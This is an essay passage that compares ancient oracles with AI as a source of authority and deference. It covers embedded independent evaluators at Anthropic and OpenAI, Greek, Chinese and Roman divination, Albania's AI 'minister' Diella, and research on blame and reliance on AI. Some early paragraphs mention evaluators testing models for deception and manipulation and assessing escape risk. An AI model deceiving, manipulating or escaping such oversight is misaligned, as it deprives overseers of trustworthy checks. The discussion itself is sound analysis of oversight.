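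On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove material in preset categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. The categories include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how the models are built, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

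METR published its first results under this arrangement on November 5, and they show both the value of the access and the drawbacks of the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But it also thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then, a judgment that an evaluator trying only to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

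METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know which evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

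In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can apply known rules to private books, but an evaluator without such rules is offering an opinion, and other researchers need the evidence to challenge it.

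Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR looks more independent financially. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

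Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement is some evidence against the charge that METR depends on Anthropic. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors are stricter. On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cannot publish what employees tell them unless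 OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can disclose the refusal.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, that lasts only six weeks. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

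Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

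These evaluators are mainly looking for dangerous behaviour and weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. Transluce's work is closest to an ordinary user's concerns, since it is reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. But none of the published plans includes a check on whether a model's everyday advice favours its maker, so someone choosing between two subscriptions would learn little about such bias from even a favourable report.

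### Véliz on prediction and power

In *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that control of this kind has always been part of prediction. Kirkus Reviews quotes her claim that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." People who believe a forecast change their behaviour, so whoever issues it can steer them. Forecasts about people also require collecting data on them, and Véliz thinks this surveillance makes them easier to control. Her modern examples include the algorithms that insurers, mortgage lenders and employers use to decide whom to accept.

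Her best ancient example, in an extract on Lit Hub, is Alexander of Abonoteichus, who ran an oracle on the Black Sea in the second century AD. Customers handed in written questions sealed with wax and got them back answered, with the seal apparently unbroken. Alexander had lifted the wax with a hot needle, or broken the seal and made a new one from a plaster copy. He also kept records of his important answers and replaced any that turned out wrong with better ones, so he controlled the evidence of how good his answers were as well as the answers themselves.

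Almost all of this comes from the satirist Lucian, who loathed Alexander and accused him of attempted murder. Coins confirm that the cult existed, but not that Alexander used a needle. Even so, the trick Lucian describes would have worked, and the Athenians had made it impossible at Delphi by keeping their vases in Athens.

Véliz also points out that diviners made money from the remedies they prescribed. She sees the same pattern in social media companies that offer AI to moderate hostile posts that their own algorithms helped encourage.

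The best reply to Véliz is that her examples show the danger of letting one party control a prediction and hide its record, not a danger of prediction itself. A public hurricane forecast also changes what people do, but it helps those in the storm's path, and anyone can check it against what the storm does. People can also use predictions against powerful organisations, as when METR warns about where Anthropic's models may be heading. Examples of abuse also cannot show how often predictions are power moves.

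She also conflates making predictions about people with predicting text. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, she writes that if we did not use AI to make predictions about people, it would not tend to fabricate information. But chatbots invent court cases because they were built to predict text, and they would still do so if banks stopped using AI to score customers.

Her argument is strongest when people cannot see the forecasts made about them. Someone rejected by an employer's algorithm usually does not know what it predicted, how often it is wrong, or who chose its criteria. The employer may know all three and has little reason to disclose them.

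## Using the answer to settle and justify a public decision

An oracle's answer could help a government even if it contained no useful information, because a decision was easier to defend when a god had approved it. The approval could give the decision legitimacy, meaning that even people who disliked it accepted it as rightly made. Greek cities needed legitimacy most when they asked citizens to give something up, for instance when they sent families overseas or changed the laws.

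### Colonies and laws

Around 630 BC, the island of Thera sent settlers to found Cyrene, on the coast of Libya. A fourth-century inscription from Cyrene quotes what it presents as the original decree, though many scholars think the text is a later reworking or invention. The decree starts from Apollo's command to found the colony, but the Theraeans settle everything else themselves. They name Battus as leader, conscript sons from the island's families, and allow the settlers to come home after five years of hardship. Anyone who refuses to sail faces death. In Herodotus's version, the settlers turned back, and the islanders threw missiles at the ships to stop them landing. Apollo's command gave the Theraeans a way to justify the conscription to the families whose sons had to go.

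Greeks expected the founder of a colony to consult Delphi. Herodotus remarks that the Spartan prince Dorieus left for Libya without asking the oracle where to settle, and the Libyans and Carthaginians drove him out in the third year. He consulted the oracle before his next attempt, in Sicily, and the Pythia approved, but he died there in battle.

Xenophon says that Lycurgus, the legendary author of Sparta's laws, finished writing them and then took the leading citizens to Delphi to ask whether Sparta would do better to obey them. Apollo said yes, so Lycurgus could declare that breaking the laws was impious as well as illegal. In this story, Apollo could approve or reject the laws but had no chance to amend them.

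The same kind of approval could take power away from the people. According to Plutarch, two Spartan kings later added a clause that let the kings and elders set aside a "crooked" decision of the assembly. He says they persuaded the city that the god had ordered the change. Plutarch wrote some eight centuries afterwards, so the details are doubtful.

### Cleisthenes' ten tribes

In about 508 BC, soon after the fall of the tyrant Hippias, the Athenian politician Cleisthenes replaced the city's four old tribes with ten new ones. Each new tribe supplied a regiment to the army and 50 members to the council, and took its name from its patron hero. According to a history of the Athenian constitution from Aristotle's school, the Athenians listed a hundred heroes and the Pythia picked ten.

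The Pythia chose ten heroes from a hundred. There are about 17 trillion ways to do this, but all of them would have given Athens ten tribes, so she had no say in the reform itself. Many historians think the Athenians asked the god to decide this one detail so that people would take his help as support for the whole reform. Bowden, in *Classical Athens and the Delphic Oracle*, describes this view as part of the current orthodoxy and rejects it. According to a review of the book (2006), he argues that the tribes were going to fight under these heroes, so the Athenians wanted the best superhuman patrons they could get, and only a god could identify them. Bowden thinks the Pythia probably drew the names by lot.

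Herodotus, who wrote about a century before Aristotle's school, doesn't mention the Pythia here. He says Cleisthenes named the tribes himself and included Ajax, who was not an Athenian, because Ajax had been a neighbour and ally. Both accounts can be true if Cleisthenes put Ajax on the list and his name happened to be drawn, which had a one in ten chance.

Cleisthenes belonged to the Alcmaeonids, the family that had rebuilt Apollo's temple and, according to rumour, bribed the Pythia, so an opponent could reasonably have doubted her neutrality. Drawing lots would have been easier to defend than her personal choice, provided people trusted whoever conducted the draw.

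### What the approval was for

The archaeologist Catherine Morgan, whom Bowden quotes, argued in 1990 that oracles approved decisions that community leaders had in effect already made. An outside authority reassured people that the leaders were not acting purely on their own initiative, which helped create a consensus. In her view, oracles "are not a substitute for the decision-making organisation of a community", and a plan's success still depended on the thought that went into it beforehand.

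Robert Parker, a historian of Greek religion, stressed the power of the assembly. A city that could not agree might ask a god to end the deadlock, and by asking, it committed itself to obeying the answer. But a democracy could already settle disputes by voting. In *Rhetorical Questioning*, a thesis on oracles in Athenian speeches, Rochford quotes Parker's conclusion that as a guarantor of decisions an oracle is "redundant in a democracy".

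Bowden thinks both accounts understate the importance of oracles. He argues that the Athenians consulted Delphi about matters that debate could not resolve, got clear answers, and followed them because they sincerely wanted to do what the gods wished. In *Athens and Delphi in the Classical Period*, Bowden (2020) adds that consultations took place on festival days and that the envoys' visit was itself an act of worship.

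The best evidence for sincerity comes from occasions when people obeyed omens despite suffering for it. At the battle of Plataea in 479 BC, Herodotus says, Spartan soldiers took heavy casualties from Persian arrows while they waited for the sacrifices to turn out well. Xenophon's army once went hungry for several days because the entrails were unfavourable for marching or even looking for food, and most of the soldiers accepted this. The Spartan commander may have used the omens to hold his men back until the enemy came closer, and commanders could keep killing sheep, or change the proposal, until they got approval. But omens would only have worked as an excuse if the soldiers took them seriously.

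The same is true of Morgan's theory. Apollo's approval could help a leader only if many citizens believed it was really Apollo's, so her account of what leaders gained depends on something like Bowden's account of what other citizens believed. Bowden is less convincing when he extends his argument to the reasons Athens went to war. The reviewer thought his examples made it hard to tell real religious motives from pretexts used to win voters' support for a costly war.

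Parker seems right that the assembly seldom needed Delphi. Bowden's book lists 25 responses to the Athenians between 508 and 300 BC, or about one every eight years. The assembly met 40 times a year in the later fourth century. Even if nine consultations in ten have left no trace, the Athenians settled nearly all their business without asking the Pythia.

Politicians also used oracles as arguments. Rochford counts 15 oracles and stories about oracles in roughly 64 complete Athenian speeches, and compares citing them to an Australian prime minister telling voters about the country's triple-A credit rating. Demosthenes, for example, said that Zeus of Dodona agreed with him that Athens was a fortunate city. Citing an oracle strengthened a speaker's case, but the audience still decided by vote.

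### The rule in the Great Plan

The Great Plan, a chapter of the Chinese *Book of Documents*, gives a rule for combining divination with human opinion. In the story, a nobleman explains the rule to King Wu after the Zhou conquered the Shang in the eleventh century BC, but scholars usually date the text centuries later. In James Legge's translation, available as the Chinese Text Project's *Great Plan*, a ruler with doubts about a great matter should consult his own mind, then his ministers, then the common people, and finally the tortoise shell and the milfoil (yarrow) stalks. Three men interpret the signs, and the ruler follows any two who agree.

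| Ruler | Ministers | People | Tortoise | Milfoil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | For | For | For | "Great concord": welfare for the ruler and good fortune for his descendants |
| For | Against | Against | For | For | Fortunate |
| Against | For | Against | For | For | Fortunate |
| Against | Against | For | For | For | Fortunate |
| For | Against | Against | For | Against | Fortunate for internal matters, unlucky for external ones |
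| For | For | For | Against | Against | Fortunate to keep still, unlucky to act |

If the shell and the stalks both favour a plan, it needs the support of only one human party, so the ruler, his ministers or the common people can each override the other two. If the shell and the stalks both oppose the plan, nobody can override them, even when all the humans agree. When the two forms of divination agree, the ruler therefore counts for no more than the ministers as a group or the common people as a group, which is remarkable in a text about kingship.

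Five parties can agree or disagree in 32 combinations, and the table covers six. It omits every case in which the stalks are favourable and the shell is not. A story in the *Zuozhuan* suggests how a diviner would have judged such a case. When Duke Xian of Jin wanted to make his favourite his wife, the shell reading was unfavourable and the stalk reading favourable. He chose to follow the stalks. The diviner objected that the shell was the better guide, but the duke married her anyway, with disastrous results for his older sons.

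Suppose each form of divination is a coin toss. A plan that everyone wants would then meet two refusals, and have to stop, one time in four. A plan that only the ruler wants would also get full approval one time in four. This is a poor way to find good plans, but it would have made a king's power less predictable. In practice, the king also kept powers that the table leaves out. He appointed the diviners, decided which matters were doubtful enough to need the procedure, and presumably judged what the common people thought. The chapter is advice, and there is no record of a king counting everyone's views in this way.

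### Roman vetoes

In Roman augury, politicians could use bad auspices to delay an action or make it invalid, but not to determine what to do instead. The Senate turned to other sources, such as the Sibylline Books, for religious instructions.

A mistake in the auspices could invalidate an election long after it was held. In 162 BC the magistrate who had presided over the consuls' election remembered that he had made such a mistake, and both consuls resigned without anyone having to show that they had governed badly.

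A magistrate could also block an assembly by announcing that he was watching the sky, because people assumed that anyone who looked for lightning would report some. In 59 BC the consul Bibulus tried to stop a land law proposed by his fellow consul, Julius Caesar, but Caesar's supporters drove him out of the Forum. Bibulus stayed home for most of the rest of the year, sending out notices that he was watching the sky, while Caesar went on holding votes.

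The laws stayed in force. Modern scholars disagree about whether Bibulus's notices were valid, since custom seems to have required him to announce the sign in person. But the notices gave Caesar's enemies a lasting argument that everything he had passed was void. Cicero used it in 57 BC, when he claimed that the adoption of his enemy Clodius in 59 had been invalid because Bibulus was watching the sky. A year later, when he needed Caesar's goodwill, he argued that Caesar should keep his command in Gaul. The omen worked as a veto only when powerful people had an interest in respecting it.

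Cicero was an augur from about 53 BC. In *On the Laws* he praised the auspices for providing plausible reasons for delay, which had often checked the people's unjust impulses. In the second book of *On Divination*, speaking in his own name, he denied that augury foretold anything, but he still wanted Rome to keep it, out of respect for popular opinion and because it was useful to the state. He noted that lightning on the left was an excellent sign for everything except an assembly, and he explained the exception as a device to put the leading men in charge of elections, trials and laws.

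Delay can be valuable, since an assembly that has to wait may calm down. But Cicero's defence requires the public to keep believing something he was telling educated readers was false. The veto also belonged to a small group of aristocrats that included Cicero. An openly political rule, such as a compulsory week between a proposal and the vote, would have given both sides the same time to reflect.

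### AI in public office

Some politicians now ask AI models for advice. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* describes reports during the 2026 Scottish election campaign accusing Labour and Conservative members of the Scottish Parliament of relying on AI.

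Kristersson still made the final decisions, so the chatbot had no formal authority. It also added little legitimacy to them. A Greek city could justify a plan by announcing that Apollo had approved it, but a minister who announces that ChatGPT agrees with him is more likely to face questions about what he asked it.

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving AI an official title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously an AI assistant on the government's website, as a minister. He promised that public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". According to the Tirana Times, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella, so Diella had no responsibility of its own as a minister.

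Five months later, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still a chatbot and that an IT expert saw no public evidence that it made decisions independently. The actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for a million euros. She said she had licensed her face and voice for the website assistant and had learned from television that they were being used for a minister. The government said her claim had no basis.

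The agency that built Diella is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The allegations do not cover the development of Diella, and no court has convicted the officials. Newspapers noted the irony, including ABC Color in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), which marked Diella's first anniversary. The accusations also raise a practical concern, because whoever runs the system can influence what it recommends.

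Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported that "Minister Diella" presented a new model of centralised state purchasing on 17 November 2026. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Diella will assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids. Work on the new electronic system is only about to start, and the government says that decisions "will remain human". A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, according to Kokonozi (2026) in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

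Rama also said that purchases without competition fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If the figures are right, the drop came from ordinary reforms, since Diella was not deciding tenders. So far Diella has given the government a symbol of honesty that people have to take on trust, like an oracle that has not yet answered a question.

### Whether AI makes decisions easier to accept

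Surveys suggest that governments gain little legitimacy from saying that an AI made a decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people saw AI decision-makers as less legitimate than human ones. They objected less when the AI supported a human, but consistently rejected decisions an AI made alone.

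People's views could have changed since 2020, when most had never used a capable language model, but experience with AI may matter less than one would expect. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a study in which more than 1,500 workers did tasks for either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had barely affected their views on AI in government decisions. Factual information about the technology changed opinions much more.

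*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions in the United Kingdom. Trust in government rose when people read about gains in efficiency, but they felt less in control. The study attributes opposition to the risks of delegation, such as being unable to assess how a system works or contest its decisions. Athenians could not contest Apollo's answer either, but they had at least voted on whether to ask him.

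AI may discourage people from taking part in public discussions. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites research in which people were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, when they heard that an AI would run it instead of a human, even though the format was otherwise identical.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result about "losers' consent", which is whether people who don't get the outcome they wanted still accept it as fair. An AI interviewer talked to participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on policies such as a $30-an-hour minimum wage. A language model then estimated how strongly each participant would support a proposal and placed them on a chart. Other participants could click on a figure and hear that person describe their experience in their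 own voice.

The experiment presented 181 participants with decisions that went against their stated preferences and showed some of them the chart. Those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and saw others as more rational. They were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed, since the chart sometimes made divisions more obvious.

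The participants were paid volunteers judging decisions that would never take effect, so people who lose out in a real decision might be harder to satisfy. Also, the AI collected and sorted people's experiences but never told anyone that the result was correct. The participants heard from the people on the other side, much as the Athenians did when they argued about the wooden wall, and that could explain the effect even if they had no special respect for AI.

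### Who gets the blame

A politician might still consult an AI to avoid blame. CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay by anthropologists, argues that algorithms, like divination, keep any one person from bearing the burden of uncertainty. When hunters read the cracks in a burnt caribou bone to decide where to go, nobody is held responsible if they come back with nothing. The essay also describes this as a benefit, since people who fear blame may otherwise do nothing.

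Experiments suggest that following an algorithm's advice gives public officials only weak protection from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about judges who followed or ignored an algorithm's advice. They found no general shift of blame in either case, and the algorithm's advice affected blame no more than advice from other sources. But people blamed a judge more if they thought the judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

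A human adviser may protect a decision-maker from blame better than an AI does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 people judged decision-makers who had received advice, and these judges could pay to punish them. They held decision-makers less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's. But they punished decision-makers about equally in both cases, so the human adviser offered little practical protection.

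*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly found that, after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. People may see the human as the only team member who was really free to choose.

People blame AI systems to some extent. In one part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human an average blame score of 94 and the AI 25 when the human had a moderate amount of control. When the human had little control, the AI's score rose to 57, but the human's fell only to 87. People can therefore blame an AI more without greatly reducing the blame they assign to the human.

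Money is different because an AI cannot pay for a loss, so others must pay all of it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asks mock jurors to divide the fault for an accident, first with the AI included and then without it. In the study's example, a juror first assigns 15 percent of the fault to the AI. The table shows two ways to reassign that share.

| Party | AI included | Everyone's share scaled up | Deployer takes the AI's share |
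|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Company that deployed the AI | 40% | 47% | 55% |
| User | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| AI | 15% | – | – |

If compensation is reduced by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would recover about $88,000 under the first method and $90,000 under the second. Scaling up makes the victim and the user pay for part of the fault the juror assigned to the machine, even though it looks neutral. A law can prevent this by stating in advance who is responsible for the AI, as the Albanian decree did by naming Rama.

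Most of these studies describe imaginary cases to people who have no stake in them. Voters who lost money in a real scandal might be more or less forgiving. After the disaster in Sicily, the Athenians blamed both the seers who had given the advice and the politicians who had acted on it.

### Whether a lottery would do as well

If an oracle's approval helped mainly because it was neutral and final, a fair draw should have worked just as well and been much easier. Athenians were used to drawing lots. They even used them to choose their main delegate to the council that governed Delphi, though Bowden notes that they elected the advisers who went with him, presumably because those men needed expertise.

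The rival theories make different predictions about what drawing lots would have achieved in Athens. Parker's view implies that it would have been enough to break a deadlock. Morgan's implies that it would have settled a dispute but protected the leaders less from criticism, because they could not have claimed that a random draw was wise. Bowden's implies that it would not have served the purpose, because the Athenians wanted to know what Apollo preferred.

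The case of the Sacred Orgas supports Bowden on this point. Once the Athenians had shuffled the two sheets of tin into the vases, they could have opened the gold vase then and there and obeyed the sheet inside. Instead, they sent to Delphi for Apollo to choose. Asking him made the choice no fairer, so they must have thought that his choice was worth more than chance, or at least that other citizens would think so.

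People today also resist leaving serious matters to chance. In *Decisions by Coin Toss* (2010), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people often rejected a coin toss even when they agreed that no argument favoured either option. They disliked it most in matters of life and death, including cases where they thought everyone should have an equal chance. They were more willing to accept a random device as protection against bias. An oracle that worked by lot did not provoke this dislike, because believers did not regard the result as random.

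Part of AI's appeal in government may also be its neutrality. *Ad Machina* starts from the hypothesis that voters rank an algorithm below their own party's politicians but above the other party's. If neutrality is the only appeal, a coin toss would work as well, without the risk that someone has secretly trained it to favour one side.

An AI has to offer more than neutrality to be worth its risks. Suppose three qualified companies bid 1 million, 1.1 million and 1.3 million euros to build the same road. If the government chose by lottery, it would pay about 1.13 million on average, so a system that reliably found the best bid would save it about 130,000 euros on average. The government could check whether the system chose well by comparing its choices with the cost and quality of the finished roads. But neither the lottery nor the AI would help if an official had written the specifications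 so that only three friendly companies qualified.

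## When it is reasonable to defer to an answer without reasons

In Cicero's dialogue *On Divination*, his brother Quintus trusts diviners for their results, as he trusts scammony root, without knowing how either works. Cicero replies in the second book in his own voice, as Marcus.

When critics point out that diviners sometimes fail, Quintus answers that physicians and pilots do too. When they attribute the successes to luck, he says that one Venus throw, the best throw with four dice, may be luck, but a hundred in a row cannot be.

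Marcus replies that few predictions come true, and that chance can explain those that do. He tells how Hannibal, in exile, advised King Prusias to go to war. The king refused because the entrails forbade it, and Hannibal asked whether he trusted a piece of ox-meat more than a veteran commander. Marcus also thinks divination has no field of its own. The sick send for a physician, and a pilot can judge better than a prophet whether a storm is coming. Even a man unsure how to treat his parents or brothers goes to a philosopher.

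### What a record of success supports

Quintus's argument is sound in form. If a method has been right more often than chance would explain, in cases where a mistake would have been noticed, it is reasonable to trust the method on similar questions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and their patients were right to take it.

The argument fails for entrails because nobody had such a record. Scammony works within hours on a patient whom the physician can watch, so physicians would soon discover a false claim about it. Diviners used livers to predict how a campaign would end months later. Marcus asks how long the diviners' observations lasted and how they agreed on what each mark meant, since Etruscans, Egyptians and Carthaginians read entrails differently. He also points out that a second animal often gave favourable signs right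 after the first gave the worst sign. If livers carried information about the campaign, the signs from two animals killed over the same question should usually have matched.

Marcus's evidence is thin too. He says that in the civil war the soothsayers' messages to Pompey's side were nearly always wrong. If that were true of yes-or-no predictions, Pompey could have predicted events accurately by believing the opposite. Marcus was probably recalling the failures selectively, as believers do with successes.

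He also insists that a philosopher must keep asking why things happen. Quintus could agree and still take a medicine without knowing why it works. But knowing the cause helps people judge where a record of past results stops applying. A physician who has seen scammony work only on adults does not know what the same dose would do to a child.

Marcus's best argument is the comparison with experts, because a source can be better than chance and still worse than a person who is easy to consult. For language models, the result of that comparison can depend on the task. The best models in late 2026 solved nearly all of a set of hard physics problems but were little better than guessing at choosing between research proposals. By Marcus's own test, a physicist should use the model for the calculation and ask a colleague which problem to work on.

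### Reliability as enough

The philosopher Juan Durán defends computational reliabilism, a modern view similar to Quintus's. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person has good grounds for believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time, even if nobody has traced how it reached that output. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified when it is formed by a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight.

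Durán, however, asks for more than a high score. He looks for three types of "reliability indicators": the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and its standing among people competent to criticise it. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which biologists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

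Durán's test case is a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which roughly 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95 percent. When they retrained the program with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had evidently detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable, because nothing known about faces justifies inferring criminality from them. He points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens also predicted well while misrepresenting how the planets move.

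This would let people reject a measured record on the basis of existing theory, which goes well beyond Quintus. A simpler objection to the program is that its score didn't measure what a police force would want to know. The score showed how well the program separated two particular collections of photographs, and Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set. Even a program that was truly 95 percent accurate would mislead police where criminals are rare. If one person in 100 were a criminal, about five in six of the people it accused would be innocent.

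### Rare errors, human users and high stakes

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, objected that counting right answers ignores how bad the wrong ones are. One program for setting drug doses might be off by a few milligrams in 2 of every 100 cases, while another might be off by a factor of ten in 1 of every 1,000. The second is right more often, but most doctors would prefer the first. Humphreys concluded that a single grave error can be enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the percentage of right answers.

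Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) answers that such errors occur when one of the indicators was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused software that had always worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's higher speed produced a number too large for the space the software gave it. Nobody had properly checked the old software against the new flight path. Durán's answer is a good one for Ariane, where investigators found the fault, but it is less reassuring for neural networks. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when a neural network fails, nobody may be able to tell what went wrong or what to fix.

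Other critics, such as Schmidt and Blatt (2026), accept the basic idea but amend it. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, they argue that reliability is a property of a person and a system together. They describe a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice will take this as certain, while an operator who knows the robot's limits will look again. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe room.

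Schmidt and Blatt add that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. A man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays can rely on his memory if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but he should check if a mistake would ruin him. Since most users cannot assess a system themselves, they need certifiers, who in turn need a list of the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt therefore bring back some of the transparency that Durán hoped to do without, though only for specialists. Certifiers of language models have barely begun their work and have no settled standards.

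Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, challenges the view that an AI's accuracy is reason enough to defer to it, citing the results people get when they use accurate AI. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55.5 percent right alone and 53.9 percent right with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters judged job candidates, and those with an AI that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 percent accurate, because the better AI made them less careful.

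These results show that an accurate source does not guarantee good decisions, but they are weaker evidence that people need explanations. The people judging hotel reviews would have scored 86 percent by copying every answer the AI gave, so their mistake was to defer too little. Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available usually fall short of what users need. He proposes changing the AI's role so that a person makes the decision and can explain it without having to explain the AI.

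### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even a reader who accepts a reliable answer has to decide what to do with the opinion they already held. *On preemptionism*, a view the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the answer should replace it. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasoning will only drag its accuracy down. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this is dangerous with AI, because users may assume that the system has already considered everything they know, and it shows none of the hesitation that might warn them otherwise. He wants people to add the answer to their own evidence. By default they should still defer strongly to a system with a well-established advantage, but they should hold back in four situations:

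- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and a doctor is right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79 percent. Preemptionism and Lange's view both tell the doctor to go with the AI, though Lange's leaves her less confident. If a second independent doctor of the same quality also disagrees with the AI, that probability falls to 62 percent. If a third does too, it falls to 41 percent, and following the AI becomes a mistake. Preemptionism works well for one person consulting a much better source,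 but a hospital that taught all its doctors to discard their own opinions would lose evidence it could use to overrule a wrong answer.

Lange's last condition is hard to apply to an opaque source because the user cannot see which facts went into its answer. A language model's user at least knows what she typed. If she did not mention that her patient takes a blood thinner, and the model had no other access to that fact, its advice did not take the drug into account.

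*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also concludes from reliabilism that a reliable system gives its user good but defeasible reasons to use its output in acting and in further thinking. She can therefore rely on the output while staying ready to drop it.

### What institutions owe the people they judge

When a court or an employer relies on an answer without reasons, other people bear the consequences. Kate Vredenburgh, a political philosopher, argues in *The Right to Explanation* that those people have a claim to reasons. She opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and executes without telling him the charge. Her modern example is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model to rate its teachers. The city used the ratings to help decide whom to fire, and teachers could find nobody able to explain them.

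Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on "informed self-advocacy", the abilities people need to look after their interests within an institution. They need to be able to have their interests heard when it makes its rules, plan around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. A teacher who doesn't know why she scored badly can't tell what to change next year, or show that the city used another class's results if it did. The right holds against institutions that have power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them. It applies whether computers or clerks make the decisions, since both can be equally opaque.

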